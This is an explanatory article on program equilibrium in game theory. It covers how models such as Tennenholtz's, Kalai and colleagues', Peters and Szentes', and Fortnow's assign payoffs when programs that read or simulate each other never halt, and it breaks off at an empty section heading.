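# Payoffs for programs that never halt in program games

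## Program games and what happens when two programs run each other

A program game is a model in game theory in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the source code of the other players' programs as input and outputs an action for its player. This lets a player commit to a conditional policy, such as "cooperate with anyone who cooperates with me", and lets the other players check the commitment by reading the code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that the model could describe AI agents, smart contracts and transparent institutions.

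Programs can also run forever without outputting an action. An ordinary game defines payoffs only for combinations of actions, so anyone who sets up a program game has to decide what happens in this case. Game theorists have done this in several ways.

### The base game and the program game

Underneath every program game lies an ordinary game, the base game. It consists of a set of players, a finite set of actions A_i for each player i, and a utility function u_i that assigns player i a number, the payoff, for every combination of actions. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) at the same moment and without any later rounds. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, tells a simple version of the story in an interview with Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each player may either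 take $1 or give the other player $3, and cares only about their own money. Giving is cooperating, taking is defecting, and the payoffs follow:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone). Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 1.

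The program game keeps these payoffs but has each player i choose a program p_i, which reads the other players' programs and outputs an action in A_i. U_i(p_1, ..., p_n) is the payoff that player i expects once all the programs have run. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of programs (p_1, ..., p_n) in which no player i can raise U_i by switching to another program p'_i while the other players keep theirs.

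R. P. McAfee worked out the idea in an unpublished 1984 article. J. V. Howard reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and learned of McAfee's article only as his own was about to be printed. Ariel Rubinstein treated the idea in a 1998 book. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave it the form that most later work uses, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

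Howard wanted to test a philosophical argument that Anatol Rapoport had made in 1966. Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, since the other will then cooperate too. Howard thought this was clearly an unusual argument. To model it, he replaced the players with programs and, following a suggestion by Ken Binmore, let each program read its opponent's code.

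### Cooperation between identical programs

All of the early papers arrive at the same program for the prisoner's dilemma:

```
Identical(opponent):
    if opponent's code = my code: output C
    else: output D
```

Suppose both players submit a program that outputs C if the other program's text matches its own and D otherwise. The texts match, so both programs output C and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program that outputs an action, the texts no longer match and the other player's program outputs D. The player who switched then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, a loss of at least 2. The original pair is therefore a program equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is stable in a game played once. Two programs that always defect are also still in equilibrium, because no program that outputs an action can earn more than 1 against a program that always defects.

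It is less obvious that such a program can exist, because it must recognise its own full text but cannot simply store a complete copy of itself. Tennenholtz avoids the difficulty by using a language with a built-in comparison between the players' files. Howard instead constructs an algorithm with two parts, a set of instructions and a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes. Howard printed a working 37-line version in BASIC.

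He also worked out how the program, which he called MIRROR, would do in a tournament where five copies of it and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With Howard's payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each MIRROR program earns 13 points and each defector 9. With the payoffs in the table above, the totals would be 17 and 9. The MIRROR programs lose nothing against the defectors, because they defect too, and they earn more by cooperating with one another.

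The weakness of this test is that it compares the programs' text. Adding one space to the program above produces a version that plays exactly as the original does against its own copies and against all other programs, but when the two versions meet, their texts differ and both defect. Oesterheld gives another example in the interview with Filan, in which one programmer writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Both programmers intended the same policy, but their programs defect against each other and each gets a payoff of 1. Howard noticed this problem in 1988 and imagined a population split into types that cooperate within a type and defect across types, "although the differences between types are minute".

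Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the prisoner's dilemma, so that two programs could differ everywhere else and still cooperate, though that subroutine must still match exactly. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, built programs that recognise a whole family of related programs, but proved that no such program can decide for every opponent whether that opponent is another kin-recognising program of the same sort. A programmer could also include a list of acceptable opponents. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that this is still brittle, because someone has to choose the cooperators in advance and outside the program.

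### Running the opponent

A player in the prisoner's dilemma cares about the opponent's action, and the wording of the opponent's code matters only as a clue to it. A program can find that action directly by simulating the opponent, which means running the opponent's program inside itself and looking at the output. Cooper and colleagues point out that such a program treats two opponents alike whenever they act alike, so stray spaces and reworded tests in their code no longer matter. Simulation also works against code too tangled for anyone to interpret.

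Simulation has to serve the right purpose, however. Howard's first thought was a program that forecasts the opponent's action and then picks its own best reply, and he saw at once that this is pointless, since the best reply in the prisoner's dilemma is always D. The useful program copies. If one player's program outputs whatever the opponent outputs, then an opponent that cooperates earns 3 and an opponent that defects earns 1, and the opponent's owner does best by submitting a program that cooperates. Howard called this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT and imagined it on a fast computer that always has time to finish simulating slower rivals. Call the version without any such advantage in speed Copy, and write run(p, q) for the output of program p when its input is the code of q:

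```
Copy(opponent):
    a = run(opponent, Copy)
    output a
```

Notice that Copy passes its own code to the simulated opponent. It has to, because the opponent may behave differently towards different programs, and the action that matters is the one it takes against Copy. (Programs can get hold of their own code by Howard's trick, or the model can simply supply it, as Cooper and colleagues assume.)

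Two more programs help to show what a rule for endless computation has to deal with. Loop never outputs anything:

```
Loop(opponent):
    repeat forever: do nothing
```

Threat simulates its opponent and uses endless computation as a response to one particular result:

```
Threat(opponent):
    a = run(opponent, Threat)
    if a = C: output D
    else: repeat forever: do nothing
```

An opponent that cooperates with Threat gets the lone cooperator's payoff of 0. If the opponent defects, Threat never produces an action, and the opponent's payoff depends on how the model treats programs that never halt.

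### The infinite regress

Suppose Copy plays against a program that always cooperates. Copy runs the opponent, which ignores its input and outputs C, so Copy outputs C and both players get 3. Against a program that always defects, Copy runs the opponent, gets D and outputs D, and both players get 1. Copy also halts against Identical, the program from earlier, which compares the two texts, finds them different and outputs D without simulating anything. Copy then outputs D too. In each of these matches, one program chooses its output without running the other.

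Now let both players submit Copy.

1. Player 1's Copy starts. Its first line runs player 2's Copy, with player 1's code as input.
2. The simulated Copy of player 2 also starts at its first line, which runs player 1's Copy with player 2's code as input.
3. This second simulation, one level further down, again starts at the first line and runs player 2's Copy.
4. The same happens at the next level, and at every level after that.

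Each level can execute the line "output a" only after the level below it has produced an output. There is no last level, so no level ever produces one. Player 2's real program, which the game runs alongside player 1's, also never produces an output. This endless chain, in which each program simulates the other before it acts, is the infinite regress. Howard noted in 1988 that two programs of this kind "will compute indefinitely", and Barasz and colleagues avoid simulation for the same reason.

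Copy never halts when run against Copy. Suppose it finished after t steps. Those steps would include a complete run of Copy against Copy, which takes t steps, plus at least one more step for the output. So t would be at least t + 1, which is impossible for a finite number.

When two programs each copy the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent outcomes. If Copy meets a program that does the opposite of whatever its opponent does, no pair of actions is consistent with both programs. Barasz and colleagues raise this difficulty about an approach by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who look for fixed points, which are combinations of actions consistent with every player's policy. They object that in many interesting cases there are several fixed points or none. A computer running Copy against Copy executes the first line, which never finishes, rather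 than searching for a consistent pair of actions. The chain of simulations would end if some program in it occasionally acted without simulating, which is how random stopping works.

The table below gives every match between the three test programs and the opponents introduced so far, except Identical. The row program's action comes first, ∞ marks a program that never halts, and payoffs appear wherever the base game determines them.

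| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy | Loop | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy** | C, C: 3, 3 | D, D: 1, 1 | ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞ |
| **Loop** | ∞, C | ∞, D | ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞ |
| **Threat** | D, C: 4, 0 | ∞, D | ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞ |

Only three of the fifteen matches have a payoff. In nine, neither program halts. Some of these are regresses, such as Threat against Copy, where each program begins by running the other. In others, one program simulates Loop and gets stuck. In the remaining three matches, the opponent outputs an action and the row program does not, so a complete rule must assign a payoff to the player whose program halted as well as to the one whose program did not.

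### Why a model needs a rule

In general, we cannot avoid the problem by inspecting the programs beforehand and rejecting any that would run forever. Deciding whether a given program halts on a given input is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure does this correctly in every case.

Suppose a checker could take any program and any input, always finish, and correctly report whether the program halts on that input. Then we could write a program called Contrary that takes the code of a program p and uses the checker to find out whether p halts when given its own code. Contrary loops forever if the checker reports that p halts, and stops otherwise. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore loops if the checker reports that it halts, and halts if the checker reports that it doesn't. The report is wrong either way, so the checker cannot exist.

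The halting problem is partially decidable, as Nakayama explains. If you run a program that halts, you will eventually see it halt, but if it never halts, no finite wait is enough to establish that. A program that simulates its opponent has the same problem during the match, and cannot in general tell a slow opponent from one that will never halt.

The theorem concerns all programs at once, so particular cases can still be easy. The arithmetic above settles Copy against Copy, and Loop clearly runs forever. A designer can also restrict players to a narrower language in which every program halts. But when players may submit any program, some matches will produce no action, and no screening procedure can catch all of these matches without also rejecting programs that would have halted.

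The missing payoff matters even when no program loops, because a set of programs is an equilibrium only if no player would gain by switching to any other program, including Loop. The argument for cooperation between identical programs showed that a player who switches to another program that outputs an action gets at most 1. A player who switches to Loop faces an opponent that defects, and the base game assigns no payoff to that outcome. If the model gave the owner of a looping program more than 3, the cooperative equilibrium would disappear.

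Several rules are available:

- Only programs that always halt may enter, which Tennenholtz ensures with a language that has no loops.
- Every program must answer within a fixed time or a fixed number of steps, as Howard required for his tournament.
- A player whose program never halts receives a set payoff, usually a bad one.
- The payoff stays undefined when programs do not halt against each other, and players compare only programs that do halt, as in the definition that Cooper and colleagues use.
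- A program that never halts counts as having played a particular action of the base game, fixed in advance.

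## Tennenholtz's rule: only programs that always halt

Tennenholtz avoids endless computation by restricting players to a small programming language in which every program halts. Every combination of programs therefore produces a combination of actions, which has defined payoffs in the base game. The drawback is that programs in this language cannot simulate one another.

### The loop-free language

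A program in this language is a finite sequence of instructions, mostly of three kinds:

- An assignment stores an action in a variable, as in X(1,2) := (0,1).
- An IF-THEN-ELSE instruction tests whether two items are equal or unequal and continues with one of two blocks of instructions. The items can be the texts of the players' programs (P1, P2 and so on, or MY PROGRAM), the players' numbers (including MY INDEX), variables or actions.
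- A DO instruction outputs an action and ends the program.

The action in a DO instruction may be a mixed strategy, which gives a probability for each action of the base game. In the prisoner's dilemma, DO(1,0) cooperates for certain, DO(0,1) defects for certain, and DO(1/2,1/2) leaves the choice to a fair coin. The program Identical then looks like this:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0);
ELSE DO(0,1);
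STOP;
```

No instruction can send the computer back to an earlier line, so the computer executes each instruction at most once. A program with k instructions therefore stops after at most k steps.

A program can halt without outputting an action. For example, if we delete DO(0,1) from the program above, it has no action to take when the texts differ. Tennenholtz therefore requires a program to determine a valid action whatever the other players submit. We check this by confirming that every branch reaches a DO and that any variable named there already has a value. This check also rejects some harmless programs, such as one whose only branch without a DO would run if 1 = 2, but the programmer can easily add the missing instruction.

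In a footnote, he correspondingly requires programs in languages with loops to reach a DO regardless of the other players' programs.

### Payoffs for malformed programs

A player might still submit a text with a bug. Tennenholtz treats every such text as one special program, called false, which the computer does not execute. The player who submits it receives less than any outcome of the base game gives, and everyone else receives more. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where payoffs run from 0 to 4, that player could receive −1 and the other player 5.

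The formula in his manuscript reverses the inequality for the program's author, who would then earn more from a malformed program than from any outcome of the base game. This must be a slip, since his text describes a "highly negative payoff". The results would also fail, because both players would want to submit malformed programs.

With the inequality corrected, a malformed program always does worse than a valid one. It earns −1 against any opponent, while a valid program earns at least 0 against a valid opponent and 5 against a malformed one. No player submits a malformed program in equilibrium, so the rest of the analysis can ignore them. The argument would also work if a valid program earned 0 instead of 5 against a malformed one.

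### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz's main result is that the payoffs players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly the feasible and individually rational payoffs of the base game. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games.

A combination of payoffs is feasible here if the players can produce it with mixed strategies, each drawing an action independently of the others. It is individually rational if every player i gets at least the minimax payoff

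v_i = min over s_−i of max over a_i of u_i(a_i, s_−i),

where s_−i stands for the mixed strategies of all players except i. The others choose s_−i to hold player i down, and player i responds with the best available action.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose opponent cooperates with probability q does best by defecting, which earns 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q. The opponent can reduce this to 1 by never cooperating, so the minimax payoff is 1. The theorem therefore covers unequal payoffs as well as those from mutual cooperation. For example, if player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, player 1 gets (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and player 2 gets (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. Both payoffs exceed 1, so some program equilibrium produces them.

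The proof constructs this equilibrium by having all players submit the same text. For the arrangement above, the text is:

```
X(1,2) := (0,1)         (player 2's punishment of player 1)
X(2,1) := (0,1)         (player 1's punishment of player 2)
X(1,1) := (1,0)         (player 1's agreed strategy)
X(2,2) := (1/2,1/2)     (player 2's agreed strategy)
IF MY INDEX ≠ 1 THEN
    IF P1 ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN { DO(X(1, MY INDEX)); STOP }
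IF MY INDEX ≠ 2 THEN
    IF P2 ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN { DO(X(2, MY INDEX)); STOP }
DO(X(MY INDEX, MY INDEX))
```

If both players submit this text, neither program finds a difference, so both reach the last line, where player 1's program plays X(1,1) and player 2's plays X(2,2), as agreed. If player 1 submits something else, hoping for more than 1.5, player 2's program finds that P1 differs from its own text and plays X(1,2), which means defecting. Player 1 then gets at most 1. Player 2 would lose even more by switching, from 3.5 to at most 1.

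With n players, the text stores an agreed strategy for each player and, for each player i, the strategies the others use to hold i's payoff to at most v_i. If only player i switches to another program, every other player's program detects that P_i is the only text that differs and plays its part in punishing i. Player i then gets at most v_i, which is no more than the agreed payoff, so i gains nothing by switching.

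The programs in the proof never need to run one another. The test P1 ≠ MY PROGRAM compares two finite texts character by character. The punishment works against any action the deviating program might output, so the punishers don't need to predict it. Tennenholtz could therefore leave simulation out of his language and still reach all of these payoffs.

### Same text or different text

In a two-player game, the only thing a program in this language can learn about its opponent is whether their texts are the same. For a given player submitting it, the program therefore amounts to two mixed strategies, one for an opponent with the same text and one for every other opponent. Identical, for example, defects both against a program that always cooperates and against one that always defects.

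The fragility described in the previous section therefore applies to the whole language. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs with different texts can't both cooperate in equilibrium. If they both cooperate, player 2's program must cooperate with every text that differs from its own. Player 1 can then switch to a program that always defects, adding a useless assignment if necessary to keep the texts different, and earn 4 instead of 3.

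The same feature fills a gap in the theorem. Tennenholtz states that the two sets of payoffs are the same, but his proof shows only that every individually rational payoff arises in some equilibrium. Peters and Szentes observe in *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2009 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2012) that the proof does not rule out an equilibrium in which some player gets less than the minimax payoff.

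In Tennenholtz's own language, no equilibrium gives any player i less than their minimax payoff v_i. The other players' programs respond with the same mixed strategies to every text from player i that differs from all of theirs, and player i can write such a text for any action. Player i can therefore play a best reply to those mixed strategies, which earns at least v_i by the definition of the minimax payoff. This argument doesn't carry over to richer languages, where the other programs can respond differently to different texts.

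### What the rule excludes

The language has no instruction for running another program, so players cannot write Copy or Threat. It also has no loops, so they cannot write Loop. This rules out all fifteen matches between the test programs and their opponents, including the three that ended normally.

In a language that allows simulation, the three programs would still fail the requirement in Tennenholtz's footnote that a program reach a DO regardless of the other programs. Loop fails against every opponent, Threat against a program that always defects, and Copy against itself. Counting only opponents that meet the requirement doesn't help, because if Copy met it, Copy would be one of those opponents.

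Tennenholtz's definition of a malformed program also covers programs that do not always determine an action. On this reading, Copy's owner would receive the penalty in every match, even when Copy would have halted.

How hard the rule is to enforce depends on the kind of restriction. A computer can check a ban on loops by reading a program's text once, confirming that it fits the grammar and tracing its branches. But no procedure can correctly decide, for every program in a general language, whether it halts against every opponent. Take any program q and write a new program that ignores its opponent, runs q and then cooperates. The new program halts against every opponent exactly when q halts, so a procedure that could check it would solve the halting problem. Test runs cannot prove that a program always halts either, because each run that ends covers only one of infinitely many opponents.

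A designer can make the language richer without losing the guarantee, for instance by allowing loops that repeat a number of times fixed before the loop starts. But no checkable language of this kind contains every program that always halts. Suppose that we can check whether a text belongs to some language, and that all programs in the language always halt. Now consider this program:

```
Opposite(opponent):
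    if opponent's code is not in the language: output D
    else:
        a = run(opponent, opponent)
        if a = C: output D
        else: output C
```

Opposite always halts, because it runs only programs from the language, which all halt. But the language cannot contain a program that behaves like Opposite. Run against itself, such a program would have to output D if it outputs C, and C otherwise, which is impossible.

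If all programs in a language halt, they cannot simulate every program in that language and respond to the result in any way. They can simulate programs from a simpler language. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes an older model by Nigel Howard (not the J. V. Howard who wrote MIRROR) that arranges commitments in levels in a similar way. At the lowest level, players choose actions, and at each higher level they choose rules for responding to the rules one level down. This avoids the infinite regress, but Kalai and colleagues suspect that the model found few applications because it is complex.

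### Commitment devices

Kalai and colleagues guarantee an outcome without using programs. Each player i chooses a commitment device from a set D_i, and a response function R assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices (d_1, d_2). R is part of the definition of the game and the devices do not compute it, so every pair of devices has an outcome.

In one of their examples, two spouses each hire a divorce lawyer, who may be flexible or tough. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium, for the same reason that submitting two copies of Identical is. But in this model lawyers are assumed to recognise each other's type, so two flexible lawyers need not be exact copies.

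A device responds to the other player's device, not to the action that device chooses. Kalai and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two shops that each promise to undercut the other's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. In their model, an advertisement consists of a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

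Their folk theorem also reaches payoffs that Tennenholtz's does not. Consider their game of fighting or relinquishing:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players could average 5 each if a fair coin decided who fights and who relinquishes. Programs that randomise independently cannot achieve this. If each fights with probability f, each player's expected payoff is 2f² + 10f(1 − f), which is at most 3⅛ (at f = 5/8).

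Kalai and colleagues let each player choose a device with three parts: a lottery over pairs of actions, a number r_i between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices name the same lottery, the model uses the fractional part of r_1 + r_2 to draw the pair of actions. Here, a fractional part below 1/2 could mean that player 1 fights, and one above 1/2 that player 2 fights. If either player picks a number uniformly at random, the fractional part is also uniformly random whatever number the other picks, so the other player can't bias the lottery. If the devices name different lotteries, each plays its fallback action, which in this game is to fight. A player who deviates by naming a different lottery therefore gets at most 2.

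This advantage arises because Kalai and colleagues let players choose their devices at random, whereas Tennenholtz considers only definite choices of program. It has little to do with halting. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, notes that the same technique would give a similar result in Tennenholtz's model, though the programs would also need a way to read a number from the opponent's text, which Tennenholtz's grammar does not offer.

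Somebody must make sure that all the devices have well-defined responses. In the example of the shops, Kalai and colleagues give this job to the newspaper or some legal body, which would refuse an advertisement that fails to determine a price. This is easy for short advertisements, but if the devices were programs in a general language, the newspaper would again have to decide which programs always halt.

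### Definable contracts

Peters and Szentes considered using Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of computer programs, and allowing only those that always halt. They rejected this because they found the restriction arbitrary. Instead, they enlarged the set of contracts to include some that no computer could carry out.

The players write their contracts in a formal language of arithmetic, in which every text has a unique number called its Gödel code. A contract is a formula that takes the Gödel codes of the players' contracts and determines which actions its owner may take, in the simplest case only one. For each action, the formula is either true or false, even if no procedure can work out which. Peters and Szentes compare their players to parties who can go to court, and require only that the texts fix what each party must do.

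A contract that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself cannot simply contain its own Gödel code, because changing the number in the text changes the text's code. Peters and Szentes solve this problem in three steps.

1. Write a template with a blank x: "cooperate if the other contract's code is the code of the text we get by writing x into the blank of template number x; otherwise defect".
2. Work out the template's own code and call it g.
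3. Write g into the blank.

The finished contract cooperates with the text we get by writing g into the blank of template number g. That text is the finished contract itself. Howard's two-part program, with one part in quotation marks, relies on the same idea.

With such contracts, Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's. If players choose their actions and contracts without randomizing, a combination of actions can arise in equilibrium if and only if every player gets at least their minimax payoff. This minimax payoff is calculated without mixed strategies, which can make it higher. Tennenholtz's proof left out the "only if" part, which holds here because a player can always offer a contract that leaves all their own actions open. The equilibrium contracts only compare codes, so an ordinary computer could carry them out.

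They claim as a second advantage that a contract could cooperate with every contract that represents the same function as some reference contract, however it is worded, which would remove the fragility of text comparison. This claim is too strong as stated. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. For any sentence, we can write a contract that acts like the reference contract if the sentence is true and differently if it is false. A formula that picked out every contract equivalent to the reference contract would therefore give us a formula for the true sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out. A contract can still cooperate with all contracts that are provably equivalent to the reference contract in some fixed system of axioms, which is enough to deal with extra spaces and reworded tests.

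Similarly, even this much larger set of contracts has no fully general version of Copy, a contract that always matches the other contract's action. Such a contract and one that always does the opposite cannot both be definable, because any two definable contracts produce an outcome when paired, and these two would not.

### Weighing the restriction

Under Tennenholtz's rule, every combination of admissible programs has definite payoffs, so there is no need to specify what a player would gain by switching to Loop.

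However, players must coordinate on the exact text. The prisoner's dilemma has one family of texts for the payoffs (3, 3), another for (1.5, 3.5), and so on for every other individually rational pair. Two players who have different arrangements in mind, or who list the same arrangement's punishments in a different order, both defect and get 1. Kalai and colleagues discuss the same problem for a buyer and a seller who can each pick any contract in an estate agent's office, with a sale only if both sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two managing this without talking, but think it fairly likely if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. The rule gives up simulation, which would help most when the programmers never talk.

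Tennenholtz says that his simple language involves no loss of generality. His equilibria would survive if we added any programs that always halt, including ones that simulate simpler programs, because the punishment in his proof holds a deviating player to v_i whatever action that player's program outputs. Only a deviating program that never outputs an action could break them, since the base game gives no payoff for that case. Fortnow admits every program, and therefore has to set a payoff for programs that never halt.

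## Fortnow's rule: a program that never halts earns zero

Fortnow lets players submit any program, including Copy, Loop and Threat. Each player's payoff shrinks with every step their own program takes, and a player whose program never halts earns zero. Others still avoid assigning payoffs to programs that never halt, much as Tennenholtz did. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) assumes a set of programs that all halt against one another, which excludes Copy because it never halts against itself.

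### Paying for time

Fortnow's base game has two players with finitely many actions each and no negative payoffs. Player i submits a program P_i, which may be any Turing machine or any program in a general-purpose language with unlimited memory. P_i receives the code of both programs. The action it outputs is a_i, and the number of steps it takes is t_i. Programs cannot use random numbers, but players may choose between programs at random.

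A constant δ between 0 and 1 sets the cost of time. The payoffs are:

- If both programs output an action, player i gets δ^(t_i) · u_i(a_1, a_2).
- If neither program outputs an action, both players get 0.
- If only player 1's program outputs an action, player 2 gets 0 and player 1 gets δ^(t_1) · max over b of u_1(a_1, b). This is the best payoff that a_1 could earn against any action b of player 2, reduced for player 1's own running time. The same holds with the players exchanged.

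A program that stops without naming a valid action counts as one that never halts, so malformed programs need no penalty of their own.

Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10^−12, so a program that runs for a billion steps loses 0.1% of its payoff, and one that runs for a trillion steps loses about 63%. His blog post *Discounted Time* (2008) contrasts discounting with the hard deadlines of complexity theory, under which we are happy with an answer after an hour and miserable if it takes 61 minutes. With discounting, the extra minute reduces the payoff slightly less than the minute before it, and no single step separates success from failure.

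Since δ^t approaches 0 as t grows, a looping program's payoff of zero is the limit of what slower and slower programs earn. Zero works as a penalty only because the base game has no negative payoffs. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma would change nothing in an ordinary game. Under Fortnow's rule, however, a player who gets −1 from mutual defection could do better by switching to Loop and getting 0.

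In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) apply the same payoffs to programs that cannot read one another's code. They note that negative payoffs would make players procrastinate, while strictly positive payoffs ensure that in equilibrium everyone plays within a finite time. For chess, Fortnow similarly proposes 100 points for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss, so that losing is better than playing on forever. Otherwise, a player might stall on purpose. *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (2020) describes contests between programs that read each other's code, in which the weaker side can escape defeat by never halting, as long as its opponent cannot prove that it will never halt.

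The most unusual clause gives a halting player the best payoff their action allows. Fortnow includes it to avoid punishing one player when the other player's program takes a long or infinite time. Fortnow and Santhanam add that a player who has finished can spend the remaining time on something else, so only their own computation should reduce their payoff. They also allow a different discount for each player, since one may own a faster computer. If both players' payoffs halve after a second, each step reduces the payoff by roughly a millionth on a computer that performs a million steps per second, and by roughly a trillionth on one that performs a trillion.

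### The folk theorem

Fortnow's folk theorem covers any joint distribution over pairs of actions, including those that independent choices cannot produce. It requires that each player's expected payoff be at least

w_i = max over a_i of min over a_j of u_i(a_i, a_j),

where j is the other player. This is the most that player i can guarantee by announcing an action and letting the other player respond to it. Each player must also have some outcome in the game that pays more than w_i. Then for every ε > 0, there is a δ < 1 at which some equilibrium gives both players within ε of their expected payoffs.

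Fortnow calls the threshold the pure minimax payoff. His printed formulas reverse the minimum and the maximum and mix up the two utility functions, but his proof establishes the version above. The threshold w_i can be lower than the minimax payoff in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match, player 2 wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. A player facing a fair coin wins half the time, so the minimax payoff is 1/2 for both players. But w_i is 0, because an opponent can always beat a player who announces heads or tails. Fortnow's theorem therefore includes an equilibrium in which player 1 wins only one time in ten.

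The proof builds the equilibrium as follows.

1. Choose a length n and a table f that assigns a pair of actions to each string of n bits, so that a uniformly random string produces each pair with almost exactly the intended probability.
2. Each player i draws a random string r_i of n bits and writes it into their program.
3. Player 1 submits the program below, and player 2 submits its mirror image, Agreed2.

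```
Agreed1(opponent):
    if opponent's code = Agreed2 with some string r2:
        output player 1's action in f(r1 XOR r2)
    else:
        a = run(opponent, Agreed1)
        output the action that minimises player 2's payoff against a
```

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Take the game of fighting or relinquishing from the previous section. A player who fights alone gets 10, two fighters get 2 each, and a player who relinquishes gets 0. The players want a fair coin to decide who fights, so one bit is enough. Let f(0) mean that player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes, and f(1) the reverse. Both programs read both bits and compute the same XOR, so they agree on who fights, and each player's expected payoff is 5 before the discount.

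As in Kalai and colleagues' lottery, neither player can bias the coin if the other draws fairly. Player 2 wants r2 to be the opposite of r1, so as to be the fighter every time, but has to write r2 into the program before seeing r1. A program that picked its bit after reading r1 would have a different text, and player 1's program would treat it as a deviation. Player 2 also can't save time by choosing a particular string, since the running time is the same for every string.

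If player 2 submits any other program that halts, player 1's program finds out which action it outputs and plays the action that hurts player 2 most. Player 2 then gets at most w_2, which is 2 in this game. In matching pennies, if player 2 switches to a program that shows heads, player 1's program also shows heads and wins. Choosing at random between a heads program and a tails program doesn't help, because the opponent's program reads the one submitted.

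The agreed programs need a little time to compare texts, so after discounting they earn slightly less than a quick program would for the same actions. Fortnow therefore first makes sure that both players expect more than w_i by a fixed margin, if necessary by shifting some probability to each player's favourite outcome. He then chooses δ close enough to 1 that the loss from the comparison time is smaller than the margin.

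### Why the simulation is safe

When the texts match, neither program runs the other, so there is no infinite regress in equilibrium. Player 1's program simulates player 2's only if player 2 deviates. If the deviating program loops, player 1's program loops too, and both players get 0. Player 2 has still lost by deviating, which is all the equilibrium requires. Player 1's loss doesn't matter, since it occurs only after a deviation that player 2 has no reason to make.

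Player 2 also cannot switch to a program that halts while making player 1's program loop. Such a program would earn player 2 the best payoff that their action allows. But player 1's program loops only if its simulation of player 2's program does, and the simulation repeats exactly what the real program does on the same inputs, so player 2's program would loop too. For example, if player 2 switches to Copy, player 1's program runs Copy, which runs player 1's program, and so on. Neither program halts, and player 2 gets 0.

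The argument depends on the rule that programs cannot use random numbers. Suppose they could, and player 2 submitted a program for the prisoner's dilemma that loops with probability 1/3 and otherwise defects. The real program would halt with probability 2/3. Independently of that, the simulation would loop with probability 1/3, leaving player 2 with 4, and otherwise report a defection, leaving player 2 with 1. The punishment is supposed to limit player 2 to 1, but player 2 would expect 2/3 · (4/3 + 2/3) = 4/3. This deviation would not break mutual cooperation, which gives player 2 a payoff of 3, but it would break an equilibrium that gave player 2 only 1.2.

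### A game with no margin

Fortnow gives an example to show why each player needs an outcome that pays more than w_i:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 can get 1 by playing U and can never get more, so there is no extra payoff to offset a loss from computation. Expected payoffs of (1, 3) are possible in the base game if the players mix (U, L) and (D, R) equally, or if player 2 always plays R while player 1 plays U with probability 2/3.

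No equilibrium of the program game comes close to (1, 3). If player 1's program spends any time reading player 2's code, player 1 can earn slightly more by playing U immediately. In equilibrium, player 1 must therefore act at once, without checking player 2's program. To give player 2 about 3, player 1 must sometimes play U. But L earns player 2 more than R against U (5 instead of 4) and the same against D, so player 2 will play L. Player 1 then gets 0 from D and will always play U, which leads to (1, 5).

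Computation time reduces payoffs only slightly in Fortnow's model, but this rules out some equilibria that Tennenholtz's model allows. Punishments must leave a deviating player strictly worse off, not just no better off as in Tennenholtz's model, because otherwise the player would deviate to save time.

### The Largest Integer game

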